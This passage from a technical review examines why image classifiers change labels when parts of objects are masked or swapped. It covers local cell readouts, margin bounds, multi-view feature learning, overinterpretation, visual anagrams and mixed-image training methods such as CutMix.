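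Karjauv takes the gap on ImageNet-A as a sign that many errors arise when the network averages its cells. That is partly right, but the any-cell measure is also much easier to satisfy because it allows 49 attempts instead of one. If each cell's prediction were an independent random guess among 1,000 classes, at least one would be right in about 4.8 per cent of photographs, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single guess. Top-five accuracy, which also allows several attempts, is a fairer comparison, and it reduces the gap to between 8 and 14 points. A better way of combining the cells would also have to identify the right cell without using the correct label. The any-cell figures are therefore an upper limit on the accuracy possible from choosing the best cell, not an estimate of how many errors better pooling would correct.

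A test with artificial pictures gives clearer evidence that an image-level label can hide correct local evidence. Each picture contained three to five different geometric symbols, but its training label identified only one, chosen at random. No classifier could predict that choice, so the best expected accuracy was about 26 per cent, which both networks reached. In ResNet-18, however, the predictions for 94 per cent of the cells containing a symbol matched a symbol that was actually there. The figure for a small ViT was 63 per cent, though Karjauv warns that its training was too limited for a fair comparison. A network can thus learn to recognise several objects in different places when trained with only one label per picture.

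#### CNNs and transformers

On ordinary photographs, Swin and MaxViT labelled background cells with the object's class far more often than the CNNs did. When a mask hid the object, the rates for Swin and MaxViT fell by more than 50 percentage points. This suggests that attention had carried evidence from the object into the background. In one photograph of a warthog, a transformer-based model's labels for the background cells reflected the animal while it was visible and became arbitrary once it was hidden.

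The difference between the two kinds of network is not absolute. EfficientNet, a CNN, lost 31 points, more than half its original rate and proportionally close to Swin's loss. Its cells also take in pixels from well outside their own area. In all five networks, some of the background evidence remained after masking. For "basketball", background cells in several networks still ranked that class first in at least 96 per cent of photographs with the ball masked, often where players or the court were visible.

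#### The spider and the mask

A mask can mislead someone looking for the influence of context. In one photograph, ResNet-50 labelled cells on a spider "garden spider" and cells on its web "spider web". When Karjauv masked the spider, some of the web cells changed to "garden spider". This change could be mistaken for evidence that the network associates webs with spiders and relies on the web when the spider is missing.

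To test this, Karjauv removed the spider with an image generator and filled the gap with more web. The classifier then correctly labelled the web cells "spider web". Applying the same mask to this new picture changed some of these labels back to "garden spider", and so did masks of other colours. The mask itself, rather than the missing spider or the web alone, had therefore changed the predictions around it.

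This is only one photograph, and it is unclear why the mask favoured that class. The label for the whole image was "garden spider" both with and without the mask, so an ordinary flip test would have missed the effect. The case is a local example of the kind of problem that Jain and colleagues found with blank fills. Some of the background evidence that remains in the masked column of the table above may also come from the masks.

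### How far the logits must move

Whether a label flips depends on the original margin and on how far the alteration moves the logits. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved a relation between the two that holds for every image, classifier and alteration. Let γ be the margin before the alteration, ŷ the class originally predicted and Δ_j the change in the logit of class j. If the label flips, then

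γ ≤ |Δ_ŷ| + max_{j≠ŷ} |Δ_j| ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The first step holds because another class can overtake the original one only if the fall of one logit and the rise of the other together close the gap. The second holds because two numbers with a fixed sum of squares have the largest possible sum when they are equal.

In the worked example, γ is 6. With 20 donor cells, √2 ‖Δ‖ is 5.77, so the label cannot flip. With 22, it is 6.35, and the label does flip. A large movement makes a flip possible but doesn't guarantee one, since all the logits might rise together.

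Kalita and Singh tested mild alterations such as slight rotation, blur and noise. Most of the images that flipped had small margins before the alteration. Among images with similar margins, the logits moved about as far for right answers as for wrong ones. Replacing a head is a much larger alteration, so the movement of the logits probably explains more of the flips in composites. A tester should report both the original margin and how far the logits moved, because a flip from a margin of 0.1 is much weaker evidence of a fault than a flip from a margin of 6.

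They also used the bound to predict which images would keep their labels. They measured how far the alterations moved the logits of 1,000 unlabelled images and set a threshold high enough to cover most of those movements. Any new image with a margin above the threshold counts as safe. With a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, 23.2 per cent of images counted as safe, and in the worst of 84 runs only 0.3 per cent of all images counted as safe and then changed label. The threshold could also be set using composites, but the guarantee would then cover only new composites made in the same way from similar photographs.

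### The objection that every classifier must flip

Some instability is unavoidable. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that any classifier that uses at least two labels is unstable somewhere. As an image gradually blends into one with a different label, the label has to change at some point, as in the earlier example of a line moving across a picture of a dog and a cat. Arbitrarily small steps across that point change the label. In digital images the smallest step is one unit in one pixel, but the same argument applies.

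Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile. The proof shows only that an unstable image exists, and that image may be a meaningless blend that no camera would ever record. This rules out a guarantee for every possible image, but a proof that one particular photograph keeps its label under stated changes is still valid. They discuss limiting the claim to realistic images, but object that deciding which images are realistic can itself introduce errors.

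Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by adding an option to abstain. Their network calculates how much the top logit could fall and every other logit could rise under a pixel change of a given size. If another class could catch up with the top class, the network abstains. Images labelled "dog" are therefore always separated from images labelled "cat" by a region where the network abstains. The answer still changes abruptly from "dog" to no answer, but this usually does less harm than a wrong label. The method is designed for small changes in pixel values, and inserting a head is a far larger change.

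The objection therefore justifies having a boundary between two classes, but not where a classifier puts it. If a small patch over a dog's ear changes the label while people still see a dog, the boundary is in the wrong place. The objection also doesn't justify a large jump in confidence, because the probabilities can pass smoothly through 0.5 when the label changes, as they do in the worked example. Going from dog to cat requires only one change of label, so a label that switches back and forth as an insert grows, or passes through "zebra" on the way, needs another explanation. Averaging can explain how a third class gets the highest score, but that class is still a poor label for the image.

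### Diagnosing a composite

For a classifier with average pooling and a linear head, a local readout can divide the change in the logits exactly among the cells. Let A be the host class and B the class predicted after the flip. The gap between them changes by

Δ(z_A − z_B) = (1/N) Σ_i Δ(z_{i,A} − z_{i,B})

1. Compute the local logits for the original image and the composite, and check that their averages equal the networks' usual logits.
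2. Subtract the A-minus-B gap in each cell of the original from the gap in the same cell of the composite.
3. Add up the changes separately for cells inside the insert, along its border and elsewhere.
4. Repeat this with a same-class patch in the same place, to see how much of the change depends on the donor's class.

In the worked example with 22 donor cells, each of those cells contributes −14/49 and the others contribute nothing, for a total of −6.29. Real composites will be less tidy, but several patterns suggest different causes:

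| Pattern in the readout | Likely cause | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Many inserted cells change by moderate amounts | The donor's evidence outweighs what remains of the host | Ask people whether they still see the host class |
| One or two cells have extreme scores | Unlimited local scores | Clip the scores and see whether the label returns |
| Most of the change is along the border | A visible seam or mask edge | Add a similar seam without changing the content |
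| Most of the change is far from the insert | Evidence spreading between cells, or altered context | Restore the host's pixels in one region at a time |
| No cell has the new label on top | A class that scores fairly well everywhere | Look at the second and third classes in each cell |

Each cell in a 7 by 7 readout corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so one cell can contain parts of both animals. These classifiers also have no "background" class, so an empty patch of wall still gets a label. Ignoring cells with low confidence helps only a little. When Karjauv did this with ConvNeXt, the share of photographs with the object's class in the background fell from 55.2 to 45.4 per cent, but the share of object cells with the right label also fell, from 58.3 to 54.1 per cent.

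The type of head also affects the local scores. When Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 with a three-layer nonlinear head instead of a linear one, image accuracy rose from 70.5 to 71.4 per cent, but the share of object cells with the right label fell from 52.8 to 16.3 per cent. With such a head, the local scores no longer average to the image's logits, so wrong labels on object cells don't mean that the network failed to use the object.

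Attention causes a different problem, because a cell's score may reflect something elsewhere in the picture. In Swin the local scores still add up exactly, but a cell over grass may favour "dog" only because attention has passed on information from the dog. In ViTs that classify from a class token, the scores don't add up to the final logits, and the patches can also take information back from that token. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) found that this is one way uninformative background patches come to hold information about the whole image. Blocking this route in DINOv2, a widely used ViT, reduced the class token's attention to such patches by about 60 per cent.

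With transformers, a tester should therefore use the readout to choose regions, then change the pixels there. If the grass cells favour "cat" in a composite, the tester can restore the original grass and the dog's head in separate tests. If the label "dog" returns only when the head is restored, the cat evidence in the grass cells probably came from the head.

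## Finding the cause: which parts and arrangements are learned

A local readout shows where a network finds evidence for a class, but not why it finds none in other parts of the same object. For example, if a network learned to recognise cars by their wheels alone, covering the wheels removes all of its evidence, even though the windows and headlights are still visible. A network may also learn many parts but make little use of how they fit together. Neither weakness necessarily lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the usual tests can miss both.

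### Learning one part and stopping

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) explain in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* why training may stop before a network has learned every useful part. They call data "multi-view" when most pictures of a class contain several features, any one of which is enough to identify the class. For example, you can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, though a picture taken from the front may not show the wheels.

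Their thought experiment has two classes with two features each. Let the classes be cars, with wheels and windows, and cats, with eyes and ears. Of every 1,000 car pictures, 800 show both wheels and windows, 100 show only the wheels and 100 only the windows. Each also contains a faint trace of a cat feature, a tenth as strong as the real thing, such as a headlight that resembles a cat's eye. The cat pictures follow the same pattern. Training then goes through four steps:

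1. The network starts from random weights, which happen to favour one car feature, say the wheels. It quickly learns that feature and gets 900 of the 1,000 car pictures right.
2. Those 900 pictures almost stop influencing the training. The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and it pushes the correct logit up with a force of 1 − p. With two classes, this force is 0.5 at a tie but only 0.007 at a margin of 5.
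3. The 100 pictures without wheels still have an influence, but they are too few to teach the network about windows. It memorises them from incidental details instead.
4. The network now gets every training picture right but only 90 per cent of new ones, because the memorised details don't occur in new pictures.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer CNN and many classes. If a share μ of the pictures lacks one of the features, a single network misclassifies about μ/2 of new pictures. In the example, μ is 20 per cent, so the error is 10 per cent.

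They did not apply the account to composites, but the same numbers show what it would predict. Suppose that each logit is the sum of the strengths of the features the network has learned, and that every network recognises cats by their eyes. Each cell of this table gives the car logit and then the cat logit:

| Car features learned | Whole car | Wheels covered | Cat's eyes pasted over the wheels |
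|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 1.1 |
| Windows | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 1.1 |
| Both | 2 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 1.1 |

The first network labels the car with covered wheels "cat" because the headlight is the only feature left that it can use. This may be one source of labels that match nothing in the picture. With the cat's eyes pasted in, all three networks label the picture "cat", the second and third by only 0.1. A near tie seems reasonable for a picture that shows one clear feature of each class.

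#### Evidence from ensembles

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which here differ only in their random starting weights. According to the multi-view account, about half of them learn the wheels and half the windows, so the average draws on both. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The copies averaged 76.4 per cent accuracy, with little variation, and the ensemble reached 81.1 per cent. Training all ten as a single large network gave only 73.2 per cent, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come from its size.

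A single network can gain much of this advantage through knowledge distillation, which trains it to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities instead of the plain labels. This raised accuracy to 79.0 per cent. The ensemble gives a car image a small probability of being a cat because the headlight resembles a cat feature. To reproduce that probability, the new network has to learn the cat feature, even if it already gets every label right without it.

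In another test, they trained new networks on the intermediate features of an existing one and withheld seven-eighths of those features. The accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1 to 69.2 per cent, but that of ensembles fell only from 79.6 to 78.2. This fits the idea that different networks learn different features, each sufficient to classify most pictures. On artificial data without multi-view structure, ensembles brought no clear gain in accuracy.

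None of this proves that the features are parts such as wheels. Heat maps show that ten networks rely on different areas of the same cars, but these are only a few examples. Real networks also learn more than one feature per class, so covering a single part will rarely remove all the evidence for that class.

### Confident answers from 5 per cent of the pixels

The features a network learns may not be parts at all. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a network's answer the same. They call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. A set of pixels S is sufficient for class c if

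f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the probability of class c, x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S set to the average colour, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search masks the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least, then repeats this with the remaining pixels.

The researchers removed pixels from CIFAR-10 pictures until 5 per cent remained, or about 51 of 1,024. A ResNet18 trained on full pictures classified 94.8 per cent of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of the full pictures, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the remnants. Four people shown 100 of the remnants got 19.2 per cent right, while guessing would give 10 per cent. When the researchers kept a random 5 per cent of the pixels instead, the network did no better than guessing, so its success depended on which pixels were kept.

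The surviving pixels were specific to the network. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from different starting weights, correctly classified only 25.8 per cent of the first network's remnants. This result fits the multi-view account, in which equally accurate networks rely on different evidence. It also suggests that the search partly finds quirks of one network.

Carter and colleagues argue that the remnants contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained only on remnants scored about 95 per cent on test pictures reduced in the same way. But the search used the first network's prediction to decide which pixels to keep, so the pixels' positions may themselves reveal the class. Xiao and colleagues found that the size of the box left by a removed object can also reveal its class. The positions of randomly chosen pixels don't reveal the class, yet networks trained on a random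 5 per cent of pixels scored 51.3 per cent. This is far above guessing, so even a sparse sample contains a good deal of information about the class.

On ImageNet, the CNN Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1 per cent of the pixels to be at least 90 per cent confident. Many of these pixels lay near the edges. For one pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A classifier like this might keep the label "pizza" after someone covered the pizza, which would break the first rule of Tian and colleagues.

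The experiment shows that the fraction of a picture that is masked is a poor guide to the mask's effect. Covering 95 per cent of a picture can leave the label unchanged if the right pixels remain. The experiment doesn't show that a few foreign pixels could override a visible dog, because the remaining pixels appear against a blank background, which contains little evidence for any other class.

Ensembling and input dropout each increased the number of pixels the networks needed. Input dropout blanks a random fifth of the pixels in training and testing. For ResNet18, dropout lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2 to 94.2 per cent, but raised it from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage. Training a network to resist adversarial examples did not prevent overinterpretation.

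### Silhouettes with the parts in the wrong place

Even a network that has learned every part of a dog might accept those parts in any arrangement. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested this with silhouettes, which have no texture or background. When they scrambled the overall shape but kept the local features, human accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while CNNs gave the same labels as before. When they instead made small changes along the outline, people still recognised the objects easily but the networks failed.

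Nicholas Baker and James Elder published a neater version of the test in 2022. They cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear's legs then point one way and its head the other, but nearly every stretch of outline is intact. Elder's university calls these figures "Frankensteins" (York University, 2022). The flip made the animals harder for people to recognise but had no such effect on CNNs. Baker and Elder concluded that the networks don't use configural shape, which is how an object's parts fit together.

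Silhouettes are in some respects a poor test of sensitivity to arrangement. CNNs classify only about 40 per cent of them correctly, according to an earlier result cited in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, so the test uses pictures that the networks already handle badly. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) add in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that flipping the lower half leaves a symmetrical shape unchanged, and that plain black figures can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

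### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues replaced silhouettes with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For instance, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A classifier can therefore distinguish the two animals only by how the pieces are arranged.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, the generator estimated the noise twice, once for the first animal with the pieces in their original order and once for the second animal with the pieces rearranged. The program put the second estimate back into the original order and combined it with the first, so the pieces came to fit both animals. The final set has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal.

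A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. For N pairs, where x¹ and x² are the two pictures and y¹ and y² their labels, the joint score is

CSS = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x_i¹) = y_i¹ and f(x_i²) = y_i²]

Random guessing among nine animals scores 1/81, about 1.2 per cent. A classifier that ignored arrangement would give both pictures the same label, so it would score zero, although its ordinary accuracy could reach 50 per cent.

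Rearranging the pieces also creates new edges where they meet, and a classifier could use these edges instead of the whole arrangement. BagNets can test this because they use only small patches of an image. Three BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, or one to four pairs out of 72, so the edges alone are of little help.

#### Same architecture, very different scores

The researchers tested 86 trained models. The best approached the score of people, who saw each picture for 0.75 seconds, while the worst showed almost no sensitivity to arrangement. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which was which:

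| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching pictures with captions | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |

The first two are the most informative because they have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy. One named both animals in 17 of the 72 pairs and the other in 56. Each score has a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

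The cause of the gap is less clear. SigLIP models learn from web pictures with captions, so they differ from the ordinary ViT in their training data as well as their training objective. The test pictures imitate paintings in black on a grey background, and SigLIP's training data probably includes many more paintings than ImageNet does. The researchers also obtained SigLIP's answers by comparing each picture with written class names, whereas the ordinary ViT chose among ImageNet classes. Some of the 54-point gap may therefore be due to the style of the pictures or the way the answers were obtained.

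A comparison of the models' internal features suggests that arrangement accounts for much of the difference. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, pictures made of the same pieces had similar features in the early layers. By the last layers, the features of two wolves made from different pieces were more alike than those of a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. In every layer of ResNet-50, which scored 16.67 per cent, pictures made of the same pieces had more similar features than pictures of the same animal.

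Training networks on pictures with altered textures made them favour shape over texture but barely raised their joint score on the anagrams. Researchers usually measure this preference with pictures that combine the outline of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network can choose "cat" more often simply because it has become worse at recognising texture, without becoming better at recognising shape.

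#### Blocking attention

To find out how the better models combine the pieces, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14, which divides its input into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one attention layer at a time, they let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, or only to patches farther away. They never restricted the class token's attention.

Letting patches interact only with near neighbours lowered the joint score sharply, most in the middle layers, while letting them interact only with distant patches changed it little. The restrictions had less effect in the ordinary ViT-B/16. The researchers conclude that interactions between patches more than two patches apart are necessary and sufficient for a high score.

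The evidence for "necessary" is good. Each anagram piece is about four and a half patches wide, so a patch that can use only neighbours within two steps gets information mostly from its own piece. "Sufficient" is too strong, because the other layers could still pass information between neighbours. The two restrictions also differed greatly in size. At most 13 patches, including the patch itself, are within two steps, so allowing only those patches removed about 95 per cent of the total, while blocking them removed about 5 per cent.

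Across the 86 models, the joint score correlated at 0.76 with relying on the object more than the background in the composite pictures made by Xiao and colleagues, and at only 0.32 with preferring shape over texture. But models with high joint scores also tend to be recent and trained on a lot of data, and they could handle backgrounds better for other reasons.

### Outlines in fragments

Recognising a dog behind a bush often means joining up scattered pieces of its outline. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 models. They reduced photographs of everyday objects to outlines, broke the outlines into fragments and removed up to 88 per cent of the fragments. The fragments were either short lines that followed the outline or dots with no direction. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second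 and chose among 12 classes.

The researchers fitted curves of accuracy against the number of fragments. These are the approximate values the curves give, where guessing scores 8 per cent:

| Fragments left | People | Models as trained | Models with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

The last column covers models whose final layer the researchers retrained on 120 fragmented pictures. These models did as well as people when almost nothing was visible but improved much less as fragments were added. That pattern would make sense if they treated fragments as separate clues instead of joining them into a shape.

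The models behind these averages differed widely in accuracy. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without any retraining. A model's accuracy correlated with the size of its training set at 0.81, while its architecture mattered relatively little. Larger training sets tend to go with larger models and different training methods, so the correlation may overstate the effect of data alone. Models trained on more pictures also gained more from lines than from dots, as people do, which suggests they had learned to use the direction of an outline.

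A smaller experiment by Lonnqvist and colleagues avoids that problem. They trained several copies of ResNet-18, adding fragmented pictures to the ordinary ones for some of them. These copies became better at recognising fragmented objects but slightly less accurate on full-colour pictures. All the copies had the same architecture, so a small CNN can join fragments to some extent but doesn't learn to do so from ordinary photographs.

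### When CNNs learn arrangement

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, looked for the conditions under which CNNs do learn how parts fit together. Cutting up a picture damages the parts themselves and adds sharp edges, so they scrambled a network's features instead of its input. The experiment had three stages:

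1. They trained a base network in which each feature depended on only a small area, from 11 pixels wide upwards, and then froze its weights.
2. They trained a second network on the base network's grid of features. This network could combine features from the whole picture.
3. They moved the features to random positions in the grid, either throughout the second network's training or only when testing it.

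They ran this on three collections: ImageNet, photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and hand-drawn sketches of 125 kinds of object. For sketches, the second network greatly raised accuracy when the base network saw only small areas. Most of this gain depended on the features being in the right places. Scrambling the features at test time lowered accuracy severely for sketches, less for ImageNet and least for the animal photographs. Moving features only to neighbouring positions did much less harm, so most of the loss came from moving them farther away.

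A sketch has no fur or stripes to recognise. A curved line could belong to almost anything, and only its position relative to other lines shows that it is part of a horse. In an animal photograph, a patch of zebra stripes is enough to identify the animal, so training does little to teach the network where the stripes should be.

The same difference appeared between classes in ImageNet. Scrambling had the least effect on classes such as zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, and the most on classes such as water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. With the base network that saw the smallest areas, classes kept between 5 and 91 per cent of their original scores. A single flip rate for a whole test set would hide such differences, so a tester who rearranges parts should report results by class.

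Even for sketches, enlarging the area that each feature covered beyond 47 by 47 pixels, about 4 per cent of the picture, brought little further improvement. Farahat and colleagues conclude that CNNs combine small features into medium-sized ones, such as a horse's head, but don't represent the shape of the whole object. Medium-sized features may be the most useful for classification, since they are more distinctive than a single edge and more often visible than an entire outline.

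Face recognition also requires using the arrangement of parts, because all faces have the same parts. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* found that networks trained on faces respond to where the facial features are placed.

### Is learned recognition unstable by nature?

These studies show that several of the supposed causes of instability vary from model to model and change with training. This is indirect evidence against concluding, from the silhouettes and the masked pixels, that any classifier that learns its own parts from examples must be unstable. It is indirect because none of the studies measured how often a label flips when part of one class replaces part of another.

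Architecture sets some firm limits. A BagNet can't compare distant regions, however long it trains. Most networks don't have this restriction, and the two versions of ViT-B/16 show that the same basic design can use arrangement poorly or well. The sketches show that ordinary convolutional layers can also learn arrangement, to a limited extent.

The best evidence on the training objective comes from distillation, because only the target changes while the network and the pictures stay the same. Training on plain labels stops driving a network to learn new features once its answers are right, while training on an ensemble's probabilities can drive it to learn more. Later work proved that CutMix can also spread learning over more features. The comparison with SigLIP is weaker evidence about the objective because its training data also differed.

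Training data seem to matter at least as much. A CNN learned far more about arrangement from sketches than from animal photographs, and another learned to join fragments once its training set included some. *Computational origins of shape perception* removed different kinds of visual experience from the training data of general-purpose models and found that the models learned shape because they saw objects from varied, connected viewpoints. Web photographs provide little of this experience, and Lonnqvist and colleagues point out that such photographs also contain relatively few partly hidden objects.

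The claim is therefore too strong, but standard training on photographs with single labels does little to make a network learn more parts than it needs for the label, or how those parts are arranged. Learning more parts should make the network more stable when one of them is covered. Learning their arrangement could help or hurt stability. It might help a network discount a cat's ear on a dog's flank, but not a cat's head in place of the dog's, because that fits the expected layout. A network that relies on arrangement can also misclassify a single animal whose parts have been moved around, as CNNs did with the scrambled sketches.

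Training several copies of one network from different starting weights would allow a direct test of the multi-view account. If that account explains flips, covering a car's wheels should change the label for some copies, covering its windows should change it for others, and an ensemble of the copies should change its label less often than the individual copies do. Pasting the same cat's ear onto a dog's head in one image and onto its flank in another would show whether position matters, provided both patches hid equally important parts of the dog.

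## Training on masked and mixed images

Ordinary training on single-label photographs does little to make a network learn more parts of an object than it needs for classification. Masking or mixing the training images can make it learn more of them. If a grey square or a piece of a cat often covers the dog's head, the network has to learn to identify the dog from the rest of the image.

### Cutout, mixup and CutMix

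Cutout picks a random point in each training picture and covers a square around it with a constant colour. The label stays the same. The square has a fixed size and may extend past the picture's edge (Naveed, Anwar and colleagues, 2021, *Survey*). Random erasing is similar, but covers rectangles of varying size and leaves about half of the pictures unchanged.

Mixup blends two whole pictures, and their labels, in the same proportion. A label here is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class. For a host picture x_A and a donor picture x_B with labels y_A and y_B, the blend and its label are

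x̃ = λ x_A + (1 − λ) x_B

ỹ = λ y_A + (1 − λ) y_B

CutMix keeps this formula for the label but makes the picture with the earlier composite formula, x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x_A + M ⊙ x_B, with a rectangular mask M. It draws λ, the share of pixels that still show the host, at random between 0 and 1. It then cuts a rectangle with sides W√(1 − λ) and H√(1 − λ) out of a donor picture of width W and height H, and pastes it at the same position in the host.

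Suppose λ is 0.7, the host is a dog and the donor is a cat. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the pasted square has sides of about 123 pixels and covers 30 per cent of the area. The label is 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "cat", so the training loss is

−0.7 log p_dog − 0.3 log p_cat

When CutMix pastes a square from a cat image over 30% of a dog image, the training loss is lowest if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.3, a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If Cutout had covered the same square with grey, the label would still be "dog" and training would keep increasing the margin. A small margin on a composite is therefore the intended result of CutMix, and a tester who compares margins between networks should know which of them were trained with it.

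In the *CutMix* paper, a ResNet-50 trained without any of these methods classified 76.3 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77.1 per cent with Cutout, 77.4 with mixup and 78.6 with CutMix. Dividing the label in proportion to each picture's area contributed to the gain. On CIFAR-100, CutMix lowered a larger network's error from 16.5 to 14.5 per cent. The error was 15.9 per cent when the whole label went to the picture that covered more area, and 15.2 per cent when the label was always divided equally.

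These gains depend on long training. The ResNet-50 was trained for 300 passes through the training set. In the *FMix* paper, a ResNet-101 trained for only 90 passes was slightly less accurate with CutMix (76.9 per cent) than without it (77.3 per cent).

Other methods mainly change the shape of the mask. FMix generates a smooth random pattern and uses the donor's pixels wherever the pattern falls on one side of a threshold, which produces irregular blobs instead of rectangles. *Evolving Image Compositions for Feature Representation Learning* (Cascante-Bonilla, Sekhon and Qi, 2021) introduced PatchMix, which divides the picture into a 4 by 4 grid and takes each square from either picture. This allows 65,536 masks, many with scattered donor squares. PatchMix also trains the network to predict the class of the source picture for each square.

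### Tests on occluded and in-between pictures

The *CutMix* paper tested its ResNet-50 networks on two kinds of altered ImageNet picture. For occlusion, it used the blank central squares and blank borders described earlier, and measured how often the top label was wrong. For pictures between two classes, it made 50,000 mixtures from validation photographs, varied λ, and measured how often the network named neither class. That is the third-class rate. The results compare as follows with those of the network trained without these methods:

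| Training | Blank squares and borders | CutMix composites | Mixup blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | Much better | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Mixup | Slightly better | Better | Better |
| CutMix | Much better | Better | Better |

Networks trained with CutMix did nearly as well on blanked pictures as those trained with Cutout, although their training included no blanked pictures. CutMix training also helped with mixup blends, and mixup training helped with CutMix composites, but Cutout training helped only with blanked pictures. So training on labels divided between two classes seems to carry over from one kind of mixture to another, while training on missing pixels does not teach a network to handle two classes at once. The test doesn't show whether a network's choice between host and donor was sensible, because either answer counted as a success.

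Later tests had similar results for occlusion. *RandoMix* (2022) covered parts of CIFAR-100 images with black blocks and found that training methods that paste regions protected better against occlusion than methods that blend whole images. Blending protected better against noise, and training with both kinds helped with both problems. *AGVBench* (2026) masked up to half of each image in a test of identifying people by their veins. Accuracy stayed stable with Cutout, CutMix and the related method PuzzleMix, but fell quickly with the other methods.

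Mixed-image training is not a dependable defence against pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Under one simple attack, mixup raised accuracy from 8.2 to 24.4 per cent in the *CutMix* tests but lowered it from 40.9 to 18.8 per cent in *AGVBench*. *AugRmixAT* (2022) also found that training against such attacks could make networks worse at handling partial occlusion.

If a classifier can abstain, it also matters whether it is less confident about unfamiliar images. The *CutMix* paper set a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, then tested networks on images from other datasets and on random noise. The network trained without these methods rejected 26.3 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs, compared with 69.0 per cent for CutMix, 18.8 per cent for Cutout and 11.8 per cent for mixup. Composites are more like familiar images than noise is, so CutMix may help less with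 them.

These methods also complicate earlier comparisons between architectures. *TransMix* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) notes that the standard training procedure for DeiT already includes mixup and CutMix. Some of DeiT-S's large advantage over ResNet-50 on pictures with missing squares may therefore come from its training rather than its attention layers.

### A theorem about rare features

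*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) mathematically analyzes what a small network learns from plain training, Cutout and CutMix on artificial pictures. Each picture belongs to one of two classes and is made of at least eight patches. One patch contains the picture's only feature, which identifies its class, as a cat's face would. Another contains strong random noise, and the rest contain weaker noise. The feature may be common, rare or very rare in its class.

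The network has two lists of weights, w_1 and w_−1, one for each class. It scores every patch x_p separately and adds the results:

f(X) = Σ_p [φ(w_1 · x_p) − φ(w_−1 · x_p)]

The function φ is close to a straight line, with a gentler slope for negative inputs. The sign of the total determines which of the two classes the classifier predicts.

How fast the network learns a feature depends on how many pictures contain it. How fast it memorises a patch of noise depends on the noise's strength, since each patch of noise occurs in only one picture. Oh and Yun assume that the network learns common features fastest, followed by strong noise, rare features, weak noise and finally very rare features. The training methods then lead to different results:

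1. Plain training learns the common features. It fits the remaining pictures by memorising their strong noise, after which they hardly influence the training any more. The multi-view account describes a similar stall.
2. Cutout sometimes covers the strong noise and leaves the feature visible. Only weak noise then competes with the feature, so the network learns rare features too. Cutout can't cover all the weak noise at once, so very rare features still lose out.
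3. CutMix gives a label that depends on how many patches come from each picture, not on which ones. The loss is lowest when every patch of a training picture contributes equally to its class, so the network has to learn even the very rare features.

On a new picture whose feature it hasn't learned, the network does no better than a coin toss. If ρ_R and ρ_V are the shares of pictures with rare and very rare features, accuracy on new pictures is approximately:

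| Training | Accuracy | With 15% rare and 5% very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 − (ρ_R + ρ_V)/2 | 90% |
| Cutout | 1 − ρ_V/2 | 97.5% |
| CutMix | 1 | 100% |

Spreading the evidence evenly should also make part swaps less harmful. In the earlier example of a cat's head on a dog, six of the 49 cells held so much of the evidence that replacing them flipped the label. If every dog cell favoured "dog" by 6 and every inserted cell favoured "cat" by 6, the same swap would only lower the margin from 6 to (258 − 36)/49, or about 4.5.

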